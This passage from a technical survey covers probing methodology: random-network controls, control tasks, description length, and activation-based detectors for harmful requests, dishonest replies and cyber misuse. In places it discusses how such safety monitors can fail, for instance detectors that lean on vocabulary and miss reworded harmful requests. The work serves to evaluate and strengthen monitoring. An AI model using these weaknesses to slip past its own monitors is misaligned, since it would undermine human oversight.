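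Some probing set-ups require training part of the backbone. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) tests how well pretrained models represent who did what to whom. Its inputs contain a separator that the models had never seen used that way, so the researchers trained the token embeddings along with the head and froze the rest. They did the same in the control, where the layers above the embeddings were random, so both arms had the same number of trainable weights. This is a demanding control because, as Heap and colleagues note, Zhong and Andreas showed in 2024 that a random transformer can learn surprising algorithms when researchers train only its embeddings.

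### A significance test against random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some looked significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the problem in the older language model BERT with random weights. It finds "significant" correlations between the activations on 300 sentences from film reviews and whether the review was positive. A standard correction would remove these correlations. A harder problem arises when a probe really does score well above chance but would score equally well on a random network.

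The paper proposes a test for this. The researcher first trains a probe on the real network and records its score, T_obs. The researcher then draws B random networks, trains a new probe on each in exactly the same way, and counts how many of their scores equal or exceed T_obs:

p = (1 + number of null scores at or above T_obs) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match or beat the real one, p = 4/101, or about 0.040.

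The extra 1s count the real network as one of the draws. If it were no different from the random networks, its score would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 scores, so the chance of it coming first would be 1/(B + 1). With B = 100, p cannot fall below 1/101, or about 0.0099, however well the real network scores. With B = 20, the minimum is about 0.048, just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

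This floor on the p-value becomes a problem when researchers test many layers. BERT-base has 12, and dividing the 0.05 threshold by 12 to correct for multiple tests gives 0.0042. A p-value that low requires at least 239 random networks. Researchers can use fewer by running a single test on the best layer's score, as long as they also score each random network on its own best layer.

The p-value can't show how much better the real network does than the random ones, so the paper also reports effect sizes, which express that gap in standard deviations. It applies the test to three tasks, with 100 random networks in each.

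In the first task, sentiment, the probes read BERT's average activation for each of 1,000 review sentences and predict whether the review is positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those of probes on the random networks. The effect size relative to those networks rose in later layers, so the test may have missed a real difference. BERT's activations have 768 entries, and with tenfold cross-validation each probe learned from only 900 sentences. Unless regularization is strong, a probe that large can overfit badly on so little data, which would make a difference between the networks harder to detect.

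The second task is part-of-speech tagging, where the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. On 500 sentences, accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, and only those layers significantly beat the random networks. According to the paper, this doesn't necessarily mean that the other layers lack part-of-speech information. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech ("the" is a determiner), so a probe that can identify the word can usually tag it correctly.

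In the third task, ridge regressions, which are linear models with a penalty on large weights, predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's activations on their names. The score is R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions explain. This time the random networks kept Pythia's trained embeddings, which on their own gave an R² of about 0.45. After the last random layer, R² fell to about 0.38. The trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations higher than the random ones.

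The paper concludes that the trained layers encode space beyond what the embeddings contain. To show this, the trained layers have to score above 0.45, not just above the random layers' 0.38, because a layer that passed the embeddings along unchanged would score 0.45. The control can't show how much of the 0.45 comes from training. Place names in the same region often share pieces, such as "San" or "-ville", and a probe could use these even if the embeddings were random.

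The paper also suggests other nulls, including shuffled labels and random rotations of the activations. Rotations are useless as a null for most linear probes because the probe can rotate its weights to match and get the same score. If Q is a rotation, then (Qw) · (Qh) = w · h. Rotations are only useful for testing methods that read individual entries of the activation vector.

### A network that designs molecules

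In some cases, a probe scores almost as well on an untrained network as on the trained one. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, studied a network that builds molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients, using known chemical reactions. They trained linear probes on its activations for 32,054 molecules to predict 11 properties. The probe for drug-likeness, a standard score that combines several chemical properties, reached an R² of 0.586.

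The same probe on an untrained copy reached 0.581. The largest gap between the two networks on any property was 0.036, and the untrained network did slightly better on molecular size and weight. Each of these properties follows directly from the molecule's structure, which is the network's input, so the probes needed only a network that preserved that information.

In an earlier comparison in the same study, A S and colleagues also trained probes on standard chemical descriptors with no network involved, which serve as the equivalent of a text-only baseline. When the test molecules had different core structures from the training molecules, the descriptors' R² for drug-likeness fell from 0.612 to 0.568, while the network's stayed at about 0.587. They caution against concluding from this that the network had learned chemistry that generalizes, because it had tied with the untrained network.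 However, they didn't run the untrained network on this harder split.

The untrained score comes from only one random network. It varied by about 0.016 across data splits, but this doesn't measure how much it would vary across random networks.

### How much random networks differ

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) measured that variation for models of EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The study compared six pretrained models, five public and one its own, with untrained copies of each. Across 18 combinations of model and benchmark, two randomly initialized copies of the same model differed by 0.030 on average and by 0.115 at most.

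If the scores are roughly normally distributed, an average difference of 0.030 implies a standard deviation of about 0.027 for a single random network. Averaging over ten networks would reduce the uncertainty to less than 0.01. With only one network, a training gap of 0.03 on these benchmarks could easily be due to which random network was drawn.

Many of the gaps were small or negative. The table shows balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across classes) for probes that sort recordings into five stages of sleep. Guessing would give 0.2.

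| Model | Pretrained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 0.596 | 0.461 |
| LaBraM | 0.527 | 0.479 |
| Jeon and colleagues' own | 0.366 | 0.360 |
| LUNA | 0.568 | 0.593 |
| EEGPT | 0.552 | 0.584 |
| LuMamba | 0.565 | 0.601 |

A simple classifier that uses only signal strength in five frequency bands scores between 0.511 and 0.520. All five public models beat it, but three of them beat it by more with random weights than with pretrained weights. On a different task, detecting the brain's response to a rare stimulus, pretraining helped five of the six models, by 0.032 to 0.065.

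A negative gap, where a network scores lower after pretraining than with random weights, can be a real effect. Pretraining favors information that is useful for the pretraining objective, and the network may discard other information or make it harder for a linear probe to read. On one test of imagined movement, EEGPT scored 0.278 after pretraining and 0.379 with random weights, a difference much larger than the usual variation between draws.

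The control can also change how we should interpret a comparison between layers. In Jeon and colleagues' own model, a probe on an early layer beat a probe on the output by 0.202 on another movement benchmark. The early layer was also ahead by 0.183 in the untrained copy, so most of the gap came from the architecture rather than from later layers learning to discard the signal.

### Harm probes at OLMo's earliest checkpoints

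Harm probes can score very well on a network that has barely started training. In an exploratory report, Maruyama and Pace followed such probes through 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, an open language model. For each of seven kinds of harm, they took the average activation on harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, subtracted the average on harmless Alpaca prompts, and used the resulting direction as a probe.

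AUROC was about 0.9 or higher at the earliest checkpoints, including near initialization, and stayed high throughout training. Maruyama and Pace had expected it to rise as the model learned. They had chosen layer 15 because it worked best in the final model, which should have favoured the later checkpoints.

They then tested the same directions on versions of the test prompts that a language model had reworded without changing their meaning, and the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. By the end of training, scores on these prompts were high again. So the finished model had learned something about harm that carried over to new wording, but the ordinary test couldn't detect it because shared vocabulary already gave near-perfect scores.

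Maruyama and Pace also used the harmful prompts and harmless rewrites from Wang and colleagues. The directions from the random checkpoint scored only about 0.5 to 0.7 with the rewrites that kept the original grammar, but some early scores rose again with the paraphrased rewrites. The paraphrasing had given the two classes different styles, and even a random network preserves enough of the text to distinguish those styles.

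This matters for anyone who uses checkpoints to determine when a model learned a concept. If the score is already high at the first checkpoint, the curve shows nothing about learning. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), which tracks moral judgements through pretraining, guards against this on its hardest dataset by requiring the probe to beat a TF-IDF classifier by at least 10 percentage points at each checkpoint.

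### Controls that stay at chance

Some untrained controls could not have scored above chance, so their chance scores are not strong evidence that training produced the signal.

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, trained small transformers to follow a path. Each prompt lists the links in a ring of 16 nodes in shuffled order, then gives a starting node and a number of steps, and the model must report where the path ends. Their main models are looped transformers, which apply the same few layers repeatedly. Linear probes could read the intermediate nodes of the path from the trained models' activations, even though training had never rewarded the models for reporting them. Linear probes on an untrained looped model scored within 0.008 of chance.

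Sesodia and colleagues conclude that the signal comes from the trained weights, but their looped models start with the output weights of every attention and MLP component set to zero. Until training changes them, the layers add nothing and no information moves between tokens. The probe reads the activation at the space just before the answer. Before training, this activation is the same in every prompt, so the probe can only guess. The control would be more informative if the untrained model's output weights were random, so that some information could reach the space.

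The same study includes a more useful comparison. An ordinary 32-layer transformer failed to learn the task at one learning rate and usually learned it at a lower one. In the failed runs on four-step paths, the probes could read at most the first node, and only from layer 27 onward. In the successful runs the study examined, the probes could read every node. All these networks had the same architecture and amount of training, so the difference is related to learning the task rather than to training in general.

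The head can also be too restricted to use the information that a random network preserves. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, look only at whether each entry of an activation vector is positive or negative. They count a concept, such as animals, as discoverable if the sign of at least one entry separates its words from the rest of the vocabulary well enough. In three trained models they found all 175 concepts they looked for, and in a fourth they found 168 of 171. In random networks they found between 0 and 11 of 175.

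A random network still gives "dog" and "cat" different vectors that a linear probe could recognize by combining thousands of entries. But there is no reason for any single entry to be positive for most animals and negative for most other words. The best entries in the random networks scored between 0.60 and 0.68, about the same as the best entries for arbitrary groups of words in the trained models.

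### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The same control applies to methods that don't use labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. Researchers often judge these features by automated interpretability. A language model describes a feature from text where the feature is active, then a language model uses the description to predict which tokens activate the feature. AUROC measures how accurate the predictions are.

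Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on random versions of the same models. The trained and random versions got similar interpretability scores in the largest model, but the gap was wider in the smallest. Features of random networks can be easy to describe because many of them respond to a single token. For example, "active on the word *because*" can accurately describe a feature even if the network has learned nothing.

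Heap and colleagues distinguished the trained networks from the random ones with a different measurement, the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens, which measures how widely the activation is spread. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features respond to more abstract properties. In the random models, entropy tended to be lower, and the features didn't become more complex with depth. The control with a fresh random vector for every token also had high entropy, but its features were nearly impossible to describe, so high entropy alone doesn't show that a network has learned abstract features.

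### What a small gap means

A small training gap means only that this probe, on this task and data, doesn't detect what training did. The trained molecule network, for example, produces drug-like molecules that chemists can make, something its untrained copy can't do. None of the 11 probes tested the ability to choose the next reaction, which the network had been trained to do.

The gap also depends on how high the control scores. If a probe on a random network already has an AUROC of 0.97, training the network can't add more than 0.03, however much the network learns. Harder test data can lower the control's score and allow a larger gap, as Maruyama and Pace found when they reworded their prompts.

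Training may still make the information easier to learn from a few examples, and the gap may disappear only because the probe has plenty of labels. Researchers can check this by repeating the comparison with fewer labels. Jeon and colleagues did so with 10% of their training data and found no general advantage for pretraining. The gap was more than 0.02 larger than with the full data in only 5 of 18 cases, and in 3 of those 5 the pretrained model still didn't score higher.

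For a developer who only wants a working detector, a tie with a random network doesn't reduce the detector's accuracy on the test set. But it suggests that the detector may depend on vocabulary and could miss harmful requests in unfamiliar wording. The tie also means that a researcher can't use the score as evidence that the model has learned to represent harm, even if it has.

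## Control tasks and the capacity of the probe

An untrained control replaces the trained backbone with an untrained one and keeps the head. But a head with enough capacity can also produce a high score by learning the labels almost from scratch, as long as the backbone represents different inputs differently.

### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

Even a linear probe has more capacity than its simplicity suggests. In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many ways of sorting n points into two classes a flat boundary can reproduce without error. For points in d dimensions and a boundary through the origin, the number is

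C(n, d) = 2 · Σ (n − 1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1

as long as the points are in general position, which means that any d of them are linearly independent. Four points in a plane have 16 possible labellings, for example, and a line through the origin can reproduce 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of them.

Dividing C(n, d) by the total of 2ⁿ labellings gives the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 coin tosses. When n = 2d there are 2d − 1 tosses, so at most d − 1 heads means fewer heads than tails. By symmetry, that happens exactly half the time. For activation vectors with 4,096 entries, the shares are:

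| Labelled requests | Share of labellings a linear probe can fit |
|---|---|
| 4,096 or fewer | All |
| 8,000 | 98% |
| 8,192 | 50% |
| 8,400 | 1% |
| 9,000 | Less than one in a quadrillion |

The constant b in the probe's formula acts as one more dimension, which moves the halfway point from 8,192 to 8,194.

So a developer could label 3,000 requests by tossing a coin, and some linear probe would still classify every one correctly, which is why a perfect training score is no evidence about the backbone. Regularization reduces this capacity, because fitting arbitrary labels usually takes large weights. The main protection is scoring the probe on held-out requests, but this only penalizes memorizing things that appear once. If the same words or templates appear in both training and test, a probe that memorizes them will do well on both.

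### Random tags for words that recur

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a measurement on this fact. They probed ELMo, an early language model that computes a vector for each word in its context. The real task was to label each word in a collection of news text with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. The control task works as follows:

1. Give every distinct word a random tag, drawn so that each tag stays about as common as it really is. "Dog" might become a preposition.
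2. Label every occurrence of the word with that tag, in training and test alike, whatever the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations with these labels.
4. Subtract its accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real one. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The control tags follow no rule of grammar, so the probe has to recognize each word from its activation and recall its tag. Memorizing helps on the test sentences because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. The highest possible score is the share of test words that appeared in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

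| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same MLP with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

On the real tags, all five probes score within half a percentage point of each other, but on the control tags their scores differ by up to 29 points. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 entries, so the linear probe has about 46,000 weights and the large MLP about 1.07 million, enough to store tags for many words. The large MLP's 97.3% is weak evidence of how well ELMo's vectors encode grammar, since the same probe learns meaningless tags nearly as well.

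Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most common way to limit the capacity of such probes, but it did not improve the MLP's selectivity here. Shrinking the hidden layer, penalizing large weights and training on fewer sentences all improved it.

Low selectivity shows only that a probe had the capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang looked for signs of memorisation in the probes' mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, and the linear probe did so much less often. They guess that the MLP combined separate cues for plurals and proper nouns to make the distinction itself. But the MLP was also better at telling adjectives from nouns, so some of its extra capacity was useful.

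Their second task shows the same trade-off. The probe has to find each word's grammatical parent in the sentence. In the control version, each word is randomly assigned a rule that attaches it to itself, to the first word or to the last. An MLP scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler bilinear probe scored 89.0% and 82.4%, for a selectivity of 6.6. The MLP's extra 3.3 points on the real task might reflect syntax that ELMo encodes nonlinearly or just the MLP's greater ability to memorise, and selectivity can't distinguish between these explanations.

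A control task can change how two layers compare. Linear probes tag slightly worse from ELMo's second layer than from its first, 96.6% against 97.2%, but their control accuracy drops further, from 71.2% to 65.2%. An untrained network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors gives 96.3% on the real tags and 75.7% on the control, so the second layer barely beats it on tagging accuracy alone. Hewitt and Liang argue that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there must rely more on the information ELMo adds from context. That is plausible, but a control accuracy of 65% means the probe can still use a lot of information about word identity.

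Requests to a chatbot rarely repeat word for word, so a control task for a harm probe needs a recurring unit other than the exact request. If a developer generated 5,000 requests from 200 templates, they could assign each template a random label and include requests from every template in both the training and test sets. A probe that scores 95% on those random labels can recognize templates and memorize a label for each, so its score on the real labels might also come from memorization.

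### Random labels that don't recur

Many papers use a simpler control that gives each example its own random label. With this control, a probe of any capacity scores at chance on held-out examples, even if it has memorised every training label. This is because the held-out labels are independent of both the training data and the activations.

This affects a result in *Reasoning Theater*, where Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1 would eventually choose, using its activations partway through its written reasoning. An attention probe averaged 87.98% accuracy on held-out MMLU questions, while a linear probe on single tokens got 31.85%. An attention probe with random labels got 28.24%, which is about chance. Chance is above 25% here because the answers aren't evenly spread over the four options.

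Boppana and colleagues conclude from the random-label result that their probe reads information out of R1 rather than doing its own computation. If each question got its own random label, as their description suggests, the control can't support that conclusion. Test accuracy would have been at chance even for a probe large enough to solve the questions itself. The control can reveal a fault in the experiment, such as copies of training questions in the test set. Accuracy on the randomly labeled training questions would also have shown how many arbitrary labels the probe can fit.

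Two other results in the paper bear more directly on the claim. The researchers cut R1's reasoning short and prompted it to answer at once. On MMLU, its early answers also matched its eventual choice, and this method has no trained head that could have solved the questions. The same kind of attention probe also did worse on smaller models in the same family, falling from 73.4% at 32 billion weights to 55.4% at 1.5 billion. A head that solved the questions by itself should depend less on the backbone, although the drop may also occur because the smaller models' answers are harder to predict.

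The 56-point gap between the attention probe and the linear probe doesn't measure capacity alone either, because the attention probe can use every token so far, while the linear probe sees only one. Both probes also used training settings that Boppana and colleagues had tuned for the attention probe. During that tuning, the attention probe's score ranged from 25.5% to 88.0%, depending mostly on the learning rate. A linear probe trained on pooled activations, with settings tuned for it, would show how much of the gap comes from seeing more tokens.

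Shuffled labels are properly used to measure how high a score can get by chance, as the dead salmon paper also suggested. Whether the head or the backbone produces a score clearly above chance is a separate question.

### Control accuracy depends on the backbone too

Hewitt and Liang wrote that a control task "can only be learned by the probe itself". Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running the same control task on GPT-2 with its pretrained weights and with random ones. They compared an MLP, a logistic regression and their own method, which trains vectors placed before the input and reads the tag from GPT-2's next-token prediction.

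| GPT-2 weights | Method | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Learned prompt | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 |
| Pretrained | MLP | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 |
| Pretrained | Logistic regression | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 |
| Random | Learned prompt | 13.14% | 7.66% | 5.48 |
| Random | MLP | 47.89% | 45.71% | 2.18 |
| Random | Logistic regression | 38.84% | 35.76% | 3.08 |

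The MLP's control accuracy fell by 24 points when GPT-2's weights were random, which suggests that control accuracy depends on the backbone as well as the probe. The tags are random, but the probe still has to recognize the word, and some representations make this easier than others.

The two kinds of control also give opposite rankings for the learned prompt, which is the worst of the three by selectivity on the pretrained model but the best by the untrained control. It ranks best there because, on random weights, it barely beats always guessing the most common tag. Li and colleagues trust the untrained control. However, a learned prompt works through the backbone's layers, so random layers may stop it from learning anything, and its low score on them doesn't show how much it learns for itself when the layers are trained.

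The objection rules out treating control accuracy as a fixed property of a head. It is less of a problem for the measurement, because Hewitt and Liang stress that the probe and representation produce a score jointly. In terms of S(R, H, T, D), selectivity is the difference in score between the real labels and the control labels, which both belong to D. Selectivity is still a fair way to compare heads on one backbone. A difference in selectivity between backbones can come from either task accuracy or control accuracy, so researchers should report both.

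### Information and ease of extraction

A deeper objection applies to every probe. Let X be the text, Y the label and H the representation, which the model computes from X. Then

I(Y; H) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. In other words, the activations can't hold more about the label than the text does. Pimentel and colleagues pressed this point against probing in 2020. If the network never gives two different texts the same activations, nothing is lost and the two sides are equal. A trained network, a random one and the raw text then all contain exactly the same information about whether a request is harmful.

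An encrypted request contains all the information in the original, yet no ordinary probe could classify it. A head with unlimited capacity and unlimited labeled examples would score the same on the text, the encrypted text and the activations of any lossless network. Real probes score differently on these inputs only because their capacity and training labels are limited. A probe's score therefore measures how easily a certain kind of head, trained on a certain number of labeled examples, can extract the label.

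The choice of head then depends on the question. Pimentel and colleagues recommended the best-performing probe available, however complex. This makes sense for estimating information, because any weaker probe underestimates it. Hewitt and Liang wanted to know what is easy to read from a network's representation, so they preferred probes with little capacity to learn the task on their own. A developer who needs a monitor can follow Pimentel's advice, but a researcher who claims that a model represents harm should also say how simple a head can read it. Conditional probing also measures the information that a restricted class of probes can extract, but subtracts what a baseline already supplies.

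### Description length

If probes measure how easily labels can be extracted from activations, researchers can try to measure that ease directly. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) recasts probing as sending a message. Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is the cross-entropy loss expressed in bits. For example, a label with p = 0.5 takes 1 bit.

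Bob needs the probe as well, and the online code gets it to him without sending any weights. Alice sends a first small block of labels with no probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, with the same random seed, and Alice uses it to encode the second block. They retrain on both blocks, use the new probe for the third, and continue to the end. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations), summed over i from 1 to S − 1

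where K is the number of classes, t₁ the number of labels in the first block, S the number of blocks, and pᵢ the probe trained on the first i blocks. Here is an invented example with two classes and 800 labels.

| Labels | Real task, bits per label | Control task, bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| First 100, without a probe | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Next 100 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Next 200 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Last 400 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
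| Total | 290 bits | 430 bits |

By the last block the two probes perform equally well, so their final scores would match. The real task has the shorter code because its probe needed fewer examples to reach that performance.

Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tags, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Sending the labels without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

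| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Code, real tags | Code, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, before any context | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

On the word vectors, selectivity would be negative because a control tag depends only on the word, so the probe can look it up, while the real tag of a word like "run" depends on the sentence. The code length is still shorter for the real task, which indicates that it is easier to learn. Code length was also more stable than accuracy when the random seed changed. The first and second layers swapped places in accuracy, but their code lengths stayed clearly apart.

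A second version, the variational code, explicitly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and removes units that don't save enough bits to justify keeping them. On the model's first layer, it cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the control tags. Voita and Titov see this as an advantage over selectivity, because researchers don't have to search for a suitably small probe by hand.

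Code length still depends on the kind of head, the optimizer and the block sizes. Any regularity in the data also shortens the code, even a spurious one. If every harmful request in a dataset contains the word "bomb", the code will be very short. Code length therefore helps account for the probe's capacity, but it doesn't replace a text-only baseline.

### Position as the recurring unit

A control task only tests whether a probe has memorised the unit that gets the random labels, so researchers have to work out what the probe might exploit. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, did this for probes on written reasoning. They took the activation at each token of a model's reasoning and inserted it into a second run, in which the same model had to answer without reasoning. They labelled the activation "recovering"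 if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" if it did not. A linear probe then predicted the label from the activation alone.

Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score above chance by detecting a token's position and predicting the usual success rate there. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two controls to test for this. The origin control gives each position one random label, shared by every question, so a probe can only solve it by recognizing positions. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. If 40% of activations recover the answer at token 10 and 10% at token 200, shuffling keeps those rates but randomizes which questions have the positive labels. The figures below are average AUROCs over 25 reasoning tasks.

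| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The origin control shows that the activations reveal position to some extent, but the within-position control shows that this helped little with the actual labels. Selectivity against the within-position control was positive for all 50 combinations of model and task, although on one task Qwen's probe itself scored only 0.524. Unlike a control that assigns random labels to single examples, this one could have scored well above chance, so its low score is informative.

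It may still understate the role of position, because the control probes used the regularization strength that suited the real labels. Ranking activations by the success rate at their position in the training questions would measure the positional cue directly, without a probe.

The within-position control does not rule out other cues. Activations at the same position come from different questions, so a probe that recognized easy questions would beat this control without telling good moments in the reasoning from bad ones. Measuring AUROC separately within each question would rule this out. The probe could also rely on token identity if, for instance, activations at digits recover more often than those at commas. Giving each distinct token a random label, as Hewitt and Liang did with words, would show how easily the probe could exploit token identity.

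### Single neurons and averages

A head with the lowest capacity has almost nothing to learn. Its score can be the activation of a single neuron, which is one number, from one of the model's MLP layers. Researchers can pick the neuron without using labels, for example by choosing one automatically described as responding to instructions for making explosives. A monitor would need a threshold for the score, but AUROC can be computed without one. If such a neuron separates harmful requests from harmless ones, the head didn't create that separation.

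Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders, contrary to the common view that individual neurons are too tangled to interpret. This gives some reason to expect useful neurons, but they used the finding to trace how models compute their outputs, which doesn't show that single neurons make good detectors. A neuron that responds to the word "bomb" is only a keyword filter, so single-neuron detectors also need a text-only baseline.

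Using labels to choose the neuron restores some capacity. LLaMA 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in total. Counting "on means harmful" and "off means harmful" separately gives 917,504 candidate detectors. Twenty requests have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible labellings. If the neurons switched on and off like independent coin tosses, an average of about 0.9 candidates would perfectly match any given labelling of the 20 requests by chance. With 100 requests, a chance match would be practically impossible. Searching every neuron therefore adds about enough capacity to fit 20 arbitrary labels, whereas a linear probe can fit thousands.

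A low score from one neuron is weak evidence against the backbone, since the information may be spread over many neurons. An intermediate option is to average the activations of each class and score a new input by which average it resembles more:

score = cos(h, average of positives) − cos(h, average of negatives)

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) test this rule among other probes for detecting spam and dishonest replies. The rule can memorise its training labels even though no weights are fitted. For example, if 40 random vectors with 4,096 entries each are labelled by coin toss, the rule will get all 40 training labels right but do no better than chance on new vectors. This happens because each training vector is part of its own class's average, and its pull toward that average is about √(4,096/40), or 10, times the noise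 from the other vectors.

Limiting the labels is a more reliable way to limit what a head can learn. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes with only one to ten positive examples, about what a developer might have if a model misbehaved very rarely. Adding many negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty), instead of matching the number of positives, raised AUROC by 0.045 and 0.055 respectively, averaged over the five best probes. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was 0.007 or less. A probe that works after training on five positives can't have memorised a long list of harmful topics, though it could still have learned one telltale word.

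### A recurrent head with a million labels

The detector in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) is near the other end of the scale. Its head has about 350,000 weights and is recurrent, so it carries a memory from one token to the next. The researchers trained it on the frozen activations of Beam, a model with 501 billion weights, using just over a million labelled passages from transcripts of AI agents at work. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the test set, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose model that read the text, caught 72.7%. The researchers set both alarm thresholds to flag at most 5% of the harmless transcripts used for calibration.

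With 10,000 labelled passages, the recurrent head performed about as well as an MLP that reads one token at a time. With more labels, it became better than the MLP at locating harm within a transcript. It may have learned to combine information that Beam's activations spread over many tokens, or it may have learned more of the cybersecurity policy itself from a million labels, including which attack techniques usually get a harmful label. A control task could help distinguish these explanations. The researchers built many of their scenarios to cover a standard catalogue of techniques, so the control task could assign each technique a random label. If the recurrent head learned those labels much better than the MLP did, memorisation would be a serious explanation for its advantage.

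The recurrent head's lead over the MLP also depends on the test. On single requests about cyberattacks, without a long transcript, the recurrent head had an AUROC of 0.962 and the MLP 0.955, with standard errors of 0.004 and 0.005. So the recurrent head seems to help mainly when the evidence is spread over a long interaction. Alfano and colleagues were building a monitor, so it doesn't matter for their purpose whether the head or the backbone learned the policy, as long as the monitor also works on new kinds of attack.

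### Language models that describe activations

The heads with the most capacity are language models themselves. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of them to translate activations into English. The first model, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector in place of a token and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the vector. Both start as copies of the model under study. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to good reconstructions, which the researchers measure as the fraction of variance explained:

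FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the activation, ĥ its reconstruction and h̄ the average activation. Always predicting the average gives 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. On three Claude models, the autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This training needs no labels for what an activation means, but the verbalizer's descriptions can draw on its prior knowledge as well as the activation. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizers made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which training didn't reduce. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

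Good reconstruction doesn't show that a description reveals anything beyond the text. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the layers that computed the activation, so a description that quoted the whole passage could allow nearly perfect reconstruction. Before the main training, the researchers taught the verbalizer to imitate summaries that another model had written from the text alone. At that stage, the autoencoders already explained 30% to 40% of the variance.

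One control is to give a language model the text without the activations and ask it the same questions. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports strong performance on a task commonly used to evaluate descriptions of activations, without access to the studied model's internals. High scores on that task can show that activations encode the input, but not that the descriptions add anything about the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model with the full text would probably do well on all five of their main tests, and they use those tests only to compare autoencoders.

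Swapping activations tests whether a verbal reader uses them. Suppose the reader is asked to name a user's occupation from an activation, and the user is a nurse. The researcher substitutes an activation from a plumber's conversation and leaves the question unchanged. If the answer changes to "plumber", it came from the activation. If it is still "nurse", the reader was guessing or using a hint in the question. Passing this test doesn't show that the activation contains information that the text doesn't, because the plumber's text would also have revealed the occupation.

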